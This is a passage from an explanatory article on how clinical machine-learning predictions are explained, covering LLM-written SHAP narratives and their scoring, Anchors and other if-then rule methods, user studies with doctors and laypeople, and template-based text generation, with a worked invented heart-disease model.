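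5. Ordinary code writes out the main features with their values, status and effects. An LLM receives this together with the other material and writes the narrative, ending with a paragraph that draws everything together. The prompt forbids it to mention SHAP or the model's internal mechanics.

The thresholds in step 3 can conflict with the SHAP values. The table lists an age of 65 or more as a risk factor, but the average patient in the data is almost 70. A 67-year-old is therefore over the threshold but younger than the average patient in the data SHAP uses for comparison. In a model where risk rises steadily with age, the text would have to include two true statements about this patient: that their age is a risk factor and that it lowered the prediction.

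The final paragraph of the published sample links high blood urea and low urine output to heart and kidney trouble. It attributes low blood oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs and mentions acute respiratory failure as a complicating factor. Respiratory failure is not one of the 18 clinical features. It could have come from the diagnosis codes, which feed into the model in another form, or from the notes, which the model doesn't use, and a doctor reading the paragraph can't tell which.

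In NEURON, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave the prediction model information from SNOMED CT, which improved its accuracy slightly. Some of this information consists of counts of diagnoses in each category, which a person can read. The rest is a list of 32 numbers that summarise where the patient's diagnoses sit in the ontology. No single number has a clinical meaning, so the narrative can't explain what they contributed to the prediction. The ontology entries in the narrative are easier to understand, but they present medical knowledge in a different form from these numbers.

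### Who scored NEURON?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the narrative with a plain text version of the SHAP values. Each score ranges from 0 to 1 and is the average of 30 runs.

| Quality | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Overall | 0.558 | 0.807 |

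An LLM, gpt-oss:20b, gave all the scores on these measures, which the paper calls "human-aligned". It judged texts that a different LLM had written. No clinicians took part, but the researchers plan to involve them next. The 30 runs reused the same patient data, so the averages show how much the scores vary when the system writes the text again, and give little idea of how it would do on other patients.

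Almost all of the gain is in plausibility, usefulness and making sense of the case. The difference in faithfulness is 0.008, far smaller than the variation between runs. The faithfulness score is also narrower than its name suggests, because the judge rated whether a text reflected the given inputs and contributing features and did not invent causes. Like the human readers in Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, the judge could not see the model's computation.

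On another score, which has a firmer basis, the narratives mentioned features that made up 94.2% of the "SHAP mass", the total size of the leading SHAP values regardless of sign. The score is high partly because code supplies the main features to the LLM and the prompt requires it to cover them. The score also leaves out the 32 numbers, and it counts a feature as covered even if the text gets its effect backwards. The narratives scored about 0.72 on a stricter measure, which requires the right name, value and direction together.

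The LLM also added information found in none of its sources, despite the rules in the prompt. A smaller model the team tried sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed neither.

### Do LLMs cite the evidence that experts would?

If the LLM makes the prediction itself, there may be no SHAP values to compare its explanation with. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the explanation relies on evidence that experts consider relevant. Its seven tasks come from cosmology, psychology and medicine. The medical tasks are predicting sepsis from health records, predicting cardiac arrest from heart traces, and identifying safe and unsafe areas in images of gallbladder surgery.

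For each task, the team used an LLM to draft a list of criteria from the research literature, and experts corrected it. The experts left about 90% of the draft unchanged, so the lists may reflect the LLM's draft as well as the experts' judgment. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid deterioration and death more likely.

Another LLM, GPT-5-mini, then scores each explanation. It splits the text into claims, merges duplicates, and gives zero to claims that have no basis in the patient's data or don't help explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and gives each group 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. A claim that belongs to several groups keeps its best score, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims.

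Suppose an explanation of the invented patient's risk makes four claims: the patient's blood pressure is 160, the patient smokes, the patient is middle-aged, and the patient looks anxious. The first two might match criteria fully and the third partially, while the fourth has no basis in the data. The score would be (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. Repeating the blood pressure in different words would not raise the score.

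Havaldar and colleagues tested six LLMs with four styles of prompt on 100 cases per task. Scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology. They were lower in medicine, at 0.51 to 0.77 for gallbladder surgery, 0.22 to 0.68 for cardiac arrest and 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. Asking the LLM to reason step by step or to question itself did not reliably help. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

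Models that predicted more accurately also did not consistently score higher on how closely their explanations matched expert reasoning. This is a good reason not to treat a medically sound explanation as a sign that the prediction is right.

The scoring seems reasonable, though the checks on it were small. The experts trained machine-learning doctoral students, who reviewed 35 examples, and the experts discussed 10 to 20 for each task. The experts largely agreed with GPT-5-mini's labels, but in medicine only after the team revised the prompts further.

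However, T-FIX doesn't test faithfulness, so a false explanation in textbook terms could score higher than a true explanation of a badly built model. The correct statement that the invented patient's age lowered the prediction would probably score zero, because it seems to contradict what doctors know about age. If the record listed raised cholesterol, the false statement attributing the prediction to cholesterol could score 1.

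### True of medicine, but not of the model

An explanation can therefore become more medically accurate without describing the model more accurately. For example, an explanation for the invented patient might read, "The risk is 60% because years of high blood pressure and smoking have damaged the coronary arteries." A cardiologist might well agree, but the model had one blood pressure reading and a yes or no for smoking. It had no information about how long the patient had smoked or had high blood pressure, or about the state of the arteries. A doctor who believed the explanation might assume that the 60% already accounted for how long the patient had smoked, and so fail to adjust for it.

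Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, found signs of this trade-off. They gave an LLM a patient's data and another model's predicted risk of death, and had it write an explanation either in one step or in four, one of which was to apply clinical guidelines. The four-step version scored much higher on use of guidelines (0.76 against 0.14) and slightly higher on plausibility. But it overlapped less with the three most important SHAP features (0.08 against 0.17, on a scale where 1 means identical lists).

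This comparison covers only 14 patients and one small LLM, so the fall in overlap may be partly chance. The LLM also never received the SHAP values, so neither version was likely to match them. It used a patient's details, a number and some medical knowledge to write reasons that would fit. The study shows how plausible such guesses can be more clearly than it shows how guidelines affect an explanation that starts from SHAP.

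Giving an LLM the SHAP values does not fully solve the problem, because its general knowledge can override them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied LLM-written explanations of unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees and students. It uses the term "plausible falsehood" for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. In one dataset, having one to five years' work experience counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

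Better LLMs made this error much less often. The two smallest models presented more than half of the favourable features as reasons for the bad outcome, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 3%.

Van den Bulck and colleagues also found explanations that cited information the prediction model had never used. The prompts for the student data stated that the model did not use the student's health. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its explanations for students in poorer health, and nearly half of those mentions presented it as affecting the outcome. Poor health may well affect schoolwork, but the model did not use it for these predictions, so a doctor's letter would not help a student contest one.

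Readers can also use general knowledge to spot a model's faults, such as the lower risk that the pneumonia model assigned to patients with asthma. They can do this only if the explanation reports the strange result as it is, so that they can see that it conflicts with medical knowledge. A person or an LLM trying to write a coherent story is likely to leave out the conflict or explain it away.

### Keeping the model's reasons separate

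The simplest remedy is to mark where each statement comes from. For the invented patient, the text might read:

> The model's estimate is 60%, against 17% for the average patient, mainly because of the pressure reading of 160 and smoking. The patient's record shows that the last two readings were 150 and 155, and the guideline recommends repeating the measurement before diagnosing hypertension. The model did not use those two readings or the guideline's advice.

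A doctor can now see that a second reading of 140 would change the estimate, while a different guideline would not. Chari and colleagues do part of this by showing the source of each guideline passage. NEURON's longer text has separate sections for the model's main features and for each other source, but its final paragraph, which a busy doctor is most likely to read, mixes them together.

Source labels are more reliable when ordinary code attaches them than when an LLM reports its own sources. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) gave an LLM a patient's data together with a list of medical facts labeled by source. When the researchers removed the fact that supported an answer, the LLM never cited the missing fact. In 48 of 57 positive test cases it cited another fact from the list instead, and in the other nine it declined to answer.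 A reader who checks such a citation can confirm that the source is genuine, but not that the LLM's answer depended on it.

Another option is to check narratives automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses one LLM to extract the features, directions, order and values from a narrative. The system compares them with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. This should catch the reversed work experience, but it can't check a sentence about damaged arteries because the SHAP table has no entry for arteries. *How good is my story?* (2024) likewise treats whatever an LLM adds beyond the table as assumptions that need other tests.

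Even the part labelled "from the model" can mislead a reader who makes the wrong assumptions about it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to SHAP values that shows whether a doctor's intuitive readings of them hold for that model. For instance, a doctor can safely assume that higher pressure always means higher predicted risk in the invented model, but this may not be true in a more complex one. The paper illustrates its proposal with a hypothetical doctor, and doctors would need time to read the card in practice.

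The strictest approach derives the conclusion itself from medical knowledge. In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (2026), a program applies explicit medical rules to a patient's data and records which facts and rules led to each conclusion. The LLM only puts that record into words. The background knowledge is then the actual reason for the conclusion, as it was in MYCIN, although the LLM could still misstate that reason. But this approach requires a system that reasons with written rules, so it can't explain the prediction of an existing black box.

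## How well do if-then rules explain a prediction?

A doctor could ask MYCIN why it had requested a test result or how it had reached a diagnosis, and the program would print, in English, the rules it was using. This printout, called a trace, was faithful by construction because MYCIN reached its diagnoses by applying those same rules.

A trace shows what a program did but not why that was reasonable, as Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* in 1981. Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. Suppose such a program lowers the dose when the patient's potassium is low. The trace would show the rule, and a doctor could check the potassium. But the trace wouldn't show the reason for the rule, which is that low potassium makes the drug more likely to disturb the heart's rhythm. The program's author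 needs that fact to write the rule, but the program can calculate the dose without it, so the fact doesn't appear in the code or in a printout of it.

A programmer could write a justification for each rule by hand, but the system that Swartout (1983) described in *XPLAIN* wrote the advice program itself. It used a set of medical facts and a set of principles for acting on them to break abstract goals down, step by step, into working code. It recorded those steps, so it could trace a piece of code back to the fact and principle behind it. Swartout rebuilt major parts of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor this way.

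This works only if somebody had a medical reason for each step. The weight of 0.4 in the invented heart-disease model came from fitting data, so nobody had a medical reason for it. At best, a rule about a fitted model can correctly describe what the model does, as a MYCIN trace did for MYCIN.

### Where a rule comes from

If-then rules that look alike on a screen can have very different origins. The model may itself be a list of rules, or a separate program may have produced the rule by imitating a black-box model. A program may also have found the rule in past patients' records without using the model at all.

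*ExMo* (Mainali, Psychoula and Petitcolas, 2022) describes how a computer can learn a model that consists of an ordered list of if-then rules. The computer first cuts each numerical feature into ranges, such as ages 50 to 59, and finds combinations of ranges that occur often in the data. It then arranges some of these combinations into a list of the form "if A, then this risk; otherwise, if B, then that risk". It adds, removes or moves a rule at random tens of thousands of times, then chooses the list that best balances fit to the data against a preference for short lists and short rules. Each rule's risk is calculated by counting patients. If a rule applied to 48 past patients and 30 of them had the disease, the estimate is (30 + 1) / (48 + 2), or 62%. The added 1 and 2 stop a rule with very few patients from giving a risk of 0% or 100%.

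The rule that a patient triggers in such a list is exactly how the model reached its prediction, and some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should use only models of this kind. But each rule applies only to patients who did not meet an earlier one. If the third rule is "if over 60, then risk is 20%", it covers only people over 60 who did not meet the first two. Showing a patient the third rule alone would suggest that everyone over 60 has a 20% risk.

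Imitating a black box is harder. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of specially designed neural networks to predict whether a patient will develop a swollen arm after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Each boundary inside these networks is a threshold on a single feature, at an exactly known position. To explain one patient's prediction, an algorithm builds a rule by repeatedly adding the threshold that most improves the rule's fidelity. A second algorithm repeats this for every patient in the training data and keeps enough rules to cover them all, 301 in total. This method depends on the networks' special design; for an ordinary black box, a program has to find the conditions by trial and error.

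### How Anchors finds a rule

The best-known method for doing so comes from the inventors of LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. An anchor is a rule that holds for the case in question and nearly guarantees the model's prediction, so that the other features hardly matter. For a model f, a case x and a rule A, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\big] \ge \tau$$

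Here z is a sampled case that meets the rule's conditions, and the bracket equals 1 if the model gives z the same prediction as x and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the rule's fidelity, which Ribeiro and colleagues call precision. They set the threshold τ at 95% and, among the rules that pass, prefer the one with the highest coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules and still uses both measures.

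The simple version of the search works like this:

1. Start with an empty rule, which every case meets.
2. Make a list of candidates by adding one more condition that is true of the case.
3. For each candidate, sample cases that meet it, run the model on them, and record how often the prediction stays the same. Most of the sampling goes to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest fidelity.
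5. Stop if there is enough evidence that its fidelity is at least 95%. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The full version keeps the ten best candidates in each round, so that one bad early choice doesn't spoil the result. It then returns the passing rule with the highest coverage. It always finds a passing rule, since a rule listing every detail of the case has perfect fidelity.

To illustrate the steps with the invented model, suppose it calls a patient high-risk at 50% or more and the hospital has 980 patients. Their ages are 40, 50, 60 or 70, their blood pressures run from 100 to 160 in steps of ten, and they exercise for zero to six whole hours a week. All combinations are equally common, and one patient in five smokes. These averages match those in the SHAP calculation. The patient with the 60% risk is 50, has a blood pressure of 160, smokes and exercises two hours a week. The program can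 choose from four conditions that are true of this patient: pressure at least 150, smoker, exercise at most two hours, and age at least 50.

| Rule | Patients who meet it | Of these, high-risk | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 980 | 106 | 11% | 100% |
| Pressure at least 150 | 280 | 81 | 29% | 29% |
| ... and smoker | 56 | 33 | 59% | 5.7% |
| ... and exercise at most 2 hours | 24 | 21 | 88% | 2.4% |
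| ... and age at least 50 | 18 | 18 | 100% | 1.8% |

The explanation "High risk because the pressure is at least 150 and the patient smokes" is wrong for 23 of the 56 patients it covers, though it would satisfy most readers. One of those 23 is a 40-year-old smoker who has a pressure of 150 and exercises five hours a week. This patient's log-odds are −2.0 + 0 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = −1.4, a risk of about 20%.

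The four-condition rule has no exceptions. The lowest-risk patient who can meet it is 50, has a pressure of 150, smokes and exercises two hours. This patient's score is −2.0 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0, which is a risk of exactly 50%. Everyone else who meets the rule is older, has higher pressure or exercises less, and each of these raises the risk. But the rule covers only 18 of the 106 high-risk patients, so the hospital would need other rules for the remaining 88.

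### The price of a reliable rule

Adding a condition to a rule can never raise its coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early version of Anchors, therefore looked for the shortest rule that was reliable enough, and also used length as a stand-in for the reader's effort. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software for text still looks for the shortest such rule, because measuring coverage directly can take a lot of computation. But length is only a rough guide to coverage. Among the 980 patients, "pressure at least 150 and age at least 50" covers 210 people, while the shorter rule "smoker" covers 196.

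With real data, a rule that closely matches the model can apply to very few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on three kinds of model and three datasets, covering salaries, reoffending and loans. Average fidelity was between 93% and nearly 100%, but average coverage was 17% to 29% for loans and only 1% to 7% for reoffending. Choosing a set of rules that overlap as little as possible raises coverage a good deal. Ten such rules covered about half of the reoffending cases for one of the models.

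Borderline predictions get the longest rules. The rule for the invented patient, whose prediction was 60%, needed all four features. One man in the salary data had a 57% predicted chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, sex, age band and type of job. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such a long rule tells the reader little except that the case is close, and that LIME may be more useful here. This is a weakness in medicine, because doctors probably read explanations most carefully when a patient is borderline.

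Even a rule with perfect fidelity can mislead. The four-condition rule gives the same answer for every patient who meets it, though their risks range from 50% to 88%. It also lists "age at least 50" as a condition for high risk, but age had a negative SHAP value for this patient. Both are correct because the SHAP value compares the patient with an average 55-year-old, while the rule has to exclude 40-year-olds, some of whom would have risks below 50%.

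Fidelity also depends on who is in the sample. If none of the smokers with high pressure exercised more than two hours a week, the two-condition rule would have a fidelity of 88% instead of 59%, even if the model stayed the same. For tables of data, Anchors draws its cases from real records, which keeps the combinations realistic. But a rule computed at one hospital may be less reliable at another.

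### Luo's diabetes rules

A rule's percentage can also measure something other than fidelity. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results* (Luo, 2016) presents what it calls the first complete method for explaining any model's predictions without making them less accurate. One model predicts whether a patient will be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within a year, and a separate set of rules explains the prediction. One rule is that a patient who has had prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, and has had a body mass index of 35 or more in the past three years will get the diagnosis. A doctor sees the rule next to a suggested response, in this case a weight-loss programme.

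Luo tested the method on the winning model from a public competition, which combined eight boosted regression trees and four random forests, using the records of 9,948 American patients. Of the patients correctly predicted to get the diagnosis, 87.4% met at least one rule. They met 41.7 rules each on average, and one patient met 210. Many of these rules differed by a single condition. The rules for a typical patient contained only 3.5 things that a doctor could act on, so the program shows a handful of rules at first, choosing ones with no conditions in common where possible.

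Luo states that the program learns these rules directly from past records, so they describe the data rather than the model. Each rule has a "confidence", which is the share of past patients meeting its conditions who went on to get the diagnosis. Fidelity would be the share for whom the model predicted it. The rules are connected to the model only in that they use no features the model doesn't use, and the program shows them only when the model predicts diabetes. A different model with the same features would get the same rules. Suppose a fault had left the invented heart model with a weight of almost zero for smoking. Rules made in Luo's way could still give smoking as the reason for a high risk, because smokers in the records had more heart disease.

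In the terms used earlier, this is a justification, and it may be useful because the past outcomes of similar patients are evidence about this patient. But Luo calculated the 87.4% only for correct predictions, and 55% of the patients whom the model flagged did not get the diagnosis. If most of them also met several rules, which seems likely, seeing a rule would hardly help a doctor tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

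Luo also had a diabetes specialist list which feature values could plausibly go with diabetes. The program discarded every rule that contained any other value, reducing 2,601 rules to 415. Two other doctors then judged about 98% of the remaining rules clinically meaningful, as expected after such a filter. The filter makes the explanations plausible whatever the model does. A similar filter would have hidden the pneumonia model's strange handling of asthma, which doctors needed to see.

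### Thresholds and conflicts

If-then rules need cut-off points, and many models don't have any. The model would give the invented patient a risk of 50% at a blood pressure of 150 and 49% at 149. The four-condition rule covers 150 but not 149, although blood pressure can easily vary by more than one point between two readings on the same morning. The Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds among the limitations of Anchors in its guide to the method, because the program has to divide continuous features into ranges before it starts.

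The source of a cut-off matters to a doctor because medicine has its own cut-offs. Someone who reads "pressure at least 150" may take 150 for a clinical threshold or a number inside the model, but in the example it just happened to be in the list of conditions. Luo, like Mainali and colleagues, uses procedures that place the cuts according to the training data, so a different set of patients could move them. In the rules for Umbrico and colleagues' networks, however, the thresholds are the model's own.

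Two rules can apply to the same person and give opposite answers. Ribeiro and colleagues print two if-then rules, called anchors, for a loan model. One predicts a bad loan for a credit score of 649 or less, and the other predicts a good loan for a score from 649 to 699 and a loan of $5,400 to $10,000. As printed, both rules apply to a borrower with a score of exactly 649 who asks for $6,000.

Such conflicts should be rare among reliable rules. Each person who meets two conflicting rules must be an exception to one of them, because the model makes only one prediction per person. If each rule is wrong for at most 5% of the people it covers, the number of people who meet both can't exceed 5% of one group plus 5% of the other. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest warning the user when a conflict occurs and perhaps raising the 95% threshold.

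A rule list avoids this problem because the first rule that applies decides the answer. Luo's method avoids conflicts less satisfactorily, by building only rules that predict diabetes, even though Luo notes that patients often match rules that predict different outcomes. A doctor might therefore see five reasons to expect the disease without learning that the same records contain good reasons to doubt it.

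### Can readers use the rules?

The Anchors experiment gives the most favourable evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 26 students one or two explanations and asked them to predict the model's answer for new cases, with "I don't know" as an option. In the salary data, students who had seen one anchor were better at recognising when they didn't know. They answered for only 43% of the cases but got all of those right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered for 89% and got 68% of those right. The LIME group therefore gave more correct answers, roughly 61% of all cases against 43%, but got more than a quarter of all cases wrong.

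The students were also faster with anchors, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. In the reoffending data, however, both groups were about 98% accurate after one explanation, and the LIME group answered more than twice as many cases. All the students had taken or were taking a machine-learning course, so the study provides little evidence about doctors or patients.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested laypeople and got much weaker results. Participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and received advice to take more or less insulin than usual. One group also saw a rule, for instance that the advice was a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have been a normal dose above 30 degrees. Another group saw two similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation.

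In the first experiment, with 45 people, those who saw rules were better at naming the factor that had decided the advice. They also felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did, but they were not significantly better at predicting its advice in new situations. How well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they did. In the second experiment, with 45 other people, the advice was wrong a third of the time. Both kinds of explanation made people follow it more often, and neither significantly improved their decisions.

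Each group had only about 15 people, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The situations were also easy, and people given no explanation named the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time. Low fidelity can't be the cause, because the advice came from a fictitious system that followed a few fixed rules, and the explanations stated those rules correctly. The participants also could not decline to answer a question, as the students could. Several said they wanted to know why a rule held, an explanation that Swartout had found missing from traces forty years earlier.

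A rule may also fail to address what surprised the reader. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, studied decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of branching questions. The basic explanation is the path through the tree, which amounts to one if-then rule. The researchers compared this rule with a longer text that began with what the reader might have expected. In one example, a nursery's model gives a child priority even though the family's current childcare is good. The longer text says that such children would usually go on the waiting list, but that those with average health whose parents have demanding jobs almost always get priority.

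In 205 comparisons using the nursery data, participants preferred the longer text 112 times and the bare path 45 times. With data on telephone customers, the margin was smaller, 117 to 78, and participants clearly preferred the longer text only when the prediction had surprised them. The longer texts had about twice as many words, so length may account for part of the preference. The 83 participants gave opinions but were not tested on their understanding. More than half of the telephone group rated their own knowledge of machine learning as medium or high.

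In a second experiment, 89 people took the role of patients with a predicted risk of heart disease. They read the bare path and then chose follow-up questions. When their goal was to understand the prediction or to change it, they most often chose to ask how to get a different outcome. They couldn't learn this from the path. "Pressure at least 150" is one condition for the invented patient's high risk, but a patient with lower pressure may still be high-risk under another rule.

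### Rules and charts in an Italian hospital

Doctors may read rules differently from laypeople because they use rules at work. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten doctors in Pavia to judge predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each doctor saw ten real cases. A black box's prediction came with a SHAP chart and a tree from AraucanaXAI, a method that produces rules. A third explanation came from a Bayesian network, a model that diagrams the probabilistic dependencies between features.

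AraucanaXAI creates artificial patients similar to the real one and fits a small decision tree to them. The explanation is the real patient's path through the tree, which can be written as an if-then rule. In 48 of the study's 50 cases (96%), the tree gave the same answer as the black box. In the other two, the path led to the opposite of the prediction it was supposed to explain. Measuring this agreement is a weaker test than measuring an anchor's fidelity, because it checks only the patient in question and not others who meet the same conditions.

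The doctors liked SHAP best overall, but preferences varied by specialty. Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of their cases, while emergency doctors chose it in 44% and AraucanaXAI in 36%. Two doctors thought aloud during the task. One of them, an emergency doctor, said that AraucanaXAI's trees resembled the flowcharts used in emergency medicine. The two spent more than 30 seconds on each tree, compared with 17 seconds on a SHAP chart.

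The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. This can't be attributed to the rules, because the doctors saw all three explanations before answering and there was no group without explanations. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable.

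### Making 301 rules readable

When a model has hundreds of rules, a single prediction can come with several of them. Umbrico and colleagues tried to summarise these rules with a technique from search engines, which scores a word highly in a document if it is frequent there but rare elsewhere. They treated each rule as a document and each risk factor, such as body mass index, as a word. They then reversed the score to favour the factors that appear in most of the patient's rules. Before counting, they grouped related features, so that "former smoker" and "current smoker" counted as one factor.

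Thirty people, some of them AI experts, saw the original rules, a radar chart of the scores and a ranked list of factors. They rated the original rules as significantly harder to interpret and less useful than either the chart or the list, and the AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. The study collected only ratings and did not test whether anyone drew correct conclusions.

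The formula has a flaw that such ratings could not reveal. A word's search score is low if the word appears in every document, but also if it hardly appears at all, so the reversed score is high in both cases. Suppose a prediction has seven rules of equal length and breadth, and each factor appears at most once per rule. The published formula correctly gives the highest score to a factor that appears in all seven, but it scores a factor that appears in only one rule higher than a factor that appears in four.

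The summary also drops the conditions, which distinguish a rule from a feature attribution. One patient's list gives "never smoker" a weight of 77% but doesn't show whether never having smoked raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk, which a SHAP chart would show.

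## How can a program put a prediction's reasons into words?

A sentence such as "never having smoked lowered the predicted risk" shows whether the factor raised or lowered the risk, which "never smoker: 77%" leaves out. Natural language generation is the field of building programs that turn data into readable text. The simplest of these programs use templates, which are sentences with gaps that the program fills in for each case.

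Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, used templates to turn LIME's feature weights into sentences explaining why a neural network had refused someone credit. Sixteen people saw a table of nine features, with weights printed to as many as 19 decimal places, and 23 others read the same information as text. The text began with the total influence towards refusing credit (81%) and towards giving it (19%), then described the features from most to least influential.

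The people who read the text rated their own understanding higher, at 4.35 out of 5 against 3.63 for the table group. They were also better at recognising that the decision had not been close, probably because they didn't have to add up the numbers themselves. But when asked which features had counted in the applicant's favour, the table group made 90% of the choices correctly and the text group 64%. These features were the ones without a minus sign in the table, while the text listed all four in its last sentence. Forrest and colleagues concluded that a text shouldn't mention every feature, because that overloads the reader.

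### Giving each feature a role

A program that leaves out features needs a way to choose which ones. Biran and McKeown's 2017 paper, *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, had already described one. Their method applies to models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, as the invented heart-disease model does. For a more complex model, they suggest first fitting a simple model that approximates it around the case, as LIME does.

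The program calculates two numbers for each feature:

$$\text{effect}_i = \theta_i\, x_i \qquad\qquad \text{importance}_i = \theta_i\, \bar{x}_i$$

Here θ is the feature's weight, x is its value for this patient, and x̄ is its average value among the training cases in the predicted class. The effect is the feature's contribution to this patient's prediction, and the importance is its average contribution across those training cases.

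The program then sorts each feature's importance and effect into high and low. It counts features with positive importance as high, from the largest down, until together they make up at least 75% of the positive total. It sets the cut-off halfway between the smallest high importance and the largest low one, and applies the same cut-off to the effects. It sets a separate cut-off for features with negative importance in the same way. Biran and McKeown call each combination of importance and effect a narrative role and give each role a name.

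| | Effect high, positive | Effect low | Effect high, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance high, positive** | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| **Importance low** | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
| **Importance high, negative** | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

Missing evidence was the most original of these roles, because earlier work on explanation had mostly ignored what was absent from a case. It means the model made its prediction without support it usually has. Biran and McKeown point out that the prediction may then be shaky, or the remaining evidence may be unusually strong. The two contrarian roles arise only for features that can be negative, such as a share's recent return.

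In the example of the invented patient, suppose the people with heart disease in the training data had an average age of 64, an average blood pressure of 140 and an average of two hours of exercise a week, and that 40% of them smoked.

| Feature | Weight | This patient | Effect | Class average | Importance | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (decades over 40) | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 2.4 | +1.20 | Missing evidence |
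| Blood pressure (tens over 120) | 0.4 | 4 | +1.6 | 2.0 | +0.80 | Normal evidence |
| Smoking | 0.9 | 1 | +0.9 | 0.4 | +0.36 | Exceptional evidence |
| Exercise (hours a week) | −0.3 | 2 | −0.6 | 2 | −0.60 | Normal counter-evidence |

The positive importances add up to 2.36. Age makes up 51% of that, and age and blood pressure together make up 85%, so these two are high and smoking is low. The cut-off between them is 0.58, halfway between blood pressure's 0.80 and smoking's 0.36. Exercise is the only negative feature, so its cut-off in this example is halfway between its importance and zero, at −0.3.

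The roles are reasonable. High blood pressure is expected in a high-risk patient. Smoking is exceptional because most people with heart disease in the data didn't smoke. The 50-year-old patient is high-risk even though age contributes much less than it usually does.

### From roles to sentences

By default, the program writes about every feature whose role isn't negligible, here all four. Biran's 2017 thesis, *Data-Driven Solutions to Bottlenecks in Natural Language Generation*, contains the full templates and suggests other choices for other readers. A music service might give only the two strongest reasons for a recommendation. A doctor might want the strongest features from each group, so the text for an influenza diagnosis could list fever, sore throat and nausea as evidence, cough as missing evidence, and a rash as counter-evidence.

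The program can add definitions to these messages. Once for each model, it searches Wikipedia for short sentences whose subject is a feature's name, and rejects any with more than one other proper noun. For each prediction, it picks a few of the remaining sentences, preferring those that mention features already in the text and those that share a theme.

The text opens with the prediction. The program can join two of the messages that follow as an addition if both support the prediction or both count against it, and as a contrast if one supports it and the other counts against it. It treats missing evidence as counting against the prediction. It chooses the order of the messages partly at random, using probabilities learned from other texts for how often an addition or a contrast follows another, and it favours keeping messages about the same feature together.

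Each role has several templates that mean the same thing, and the program chooses one that follows on smoothly from the last sentence. It leaves out the connecting word half the time, and each time it uses one, it halves the chance of using that one again. For the invented patient, Biran's templates could produce this:

> The model predicts that the patient is high-risk. The main evidence is blood pressure, the force of circulating blood against the walls of the blood vessels, which is normally strong evidence. Smoking provides unusually strong evidence. Age normally provides strong evidence too, but that evidence is missing here. Exercise is strong evidence against the prediction, as it normally is.

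The third sentence stands in for a definition from Wikipedia. The rest is stilted, but it is short and names only features that the model has. It also deliberately contains no numbers. Biran and McKeown cite earlier studies in which people were more satisfied with explanations that used words such as "high" and "strong" instead of numbers.

A doctor still needs to check the wording. For example, another of Biran's templates for normal evidence would give "there is strong evidence in blood pressure, which is normal". Here "normal" means that such evidence is usual in high-risk patients, but a doctor could easily read the sentence as saying that a pressure of 160 is normal. The program chooses templates partly at random, so testers might not see that sentence before it is shown to a doctor.

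### Did exercise raise the risk or lower it?

In this text, the patient's exercise lowers the risk, but its SHAP value of +0.30 means that it raised the risk. The text, like the model's formula, compares two hours of exercise with none, while SHAP compares them with the average of three. A doctor who saw both on one screen could reasonably think that one of them was wrong. Naming the comparison would help: "Two hours of exercise a week lowered the risk compared with none, but the average patient does three."

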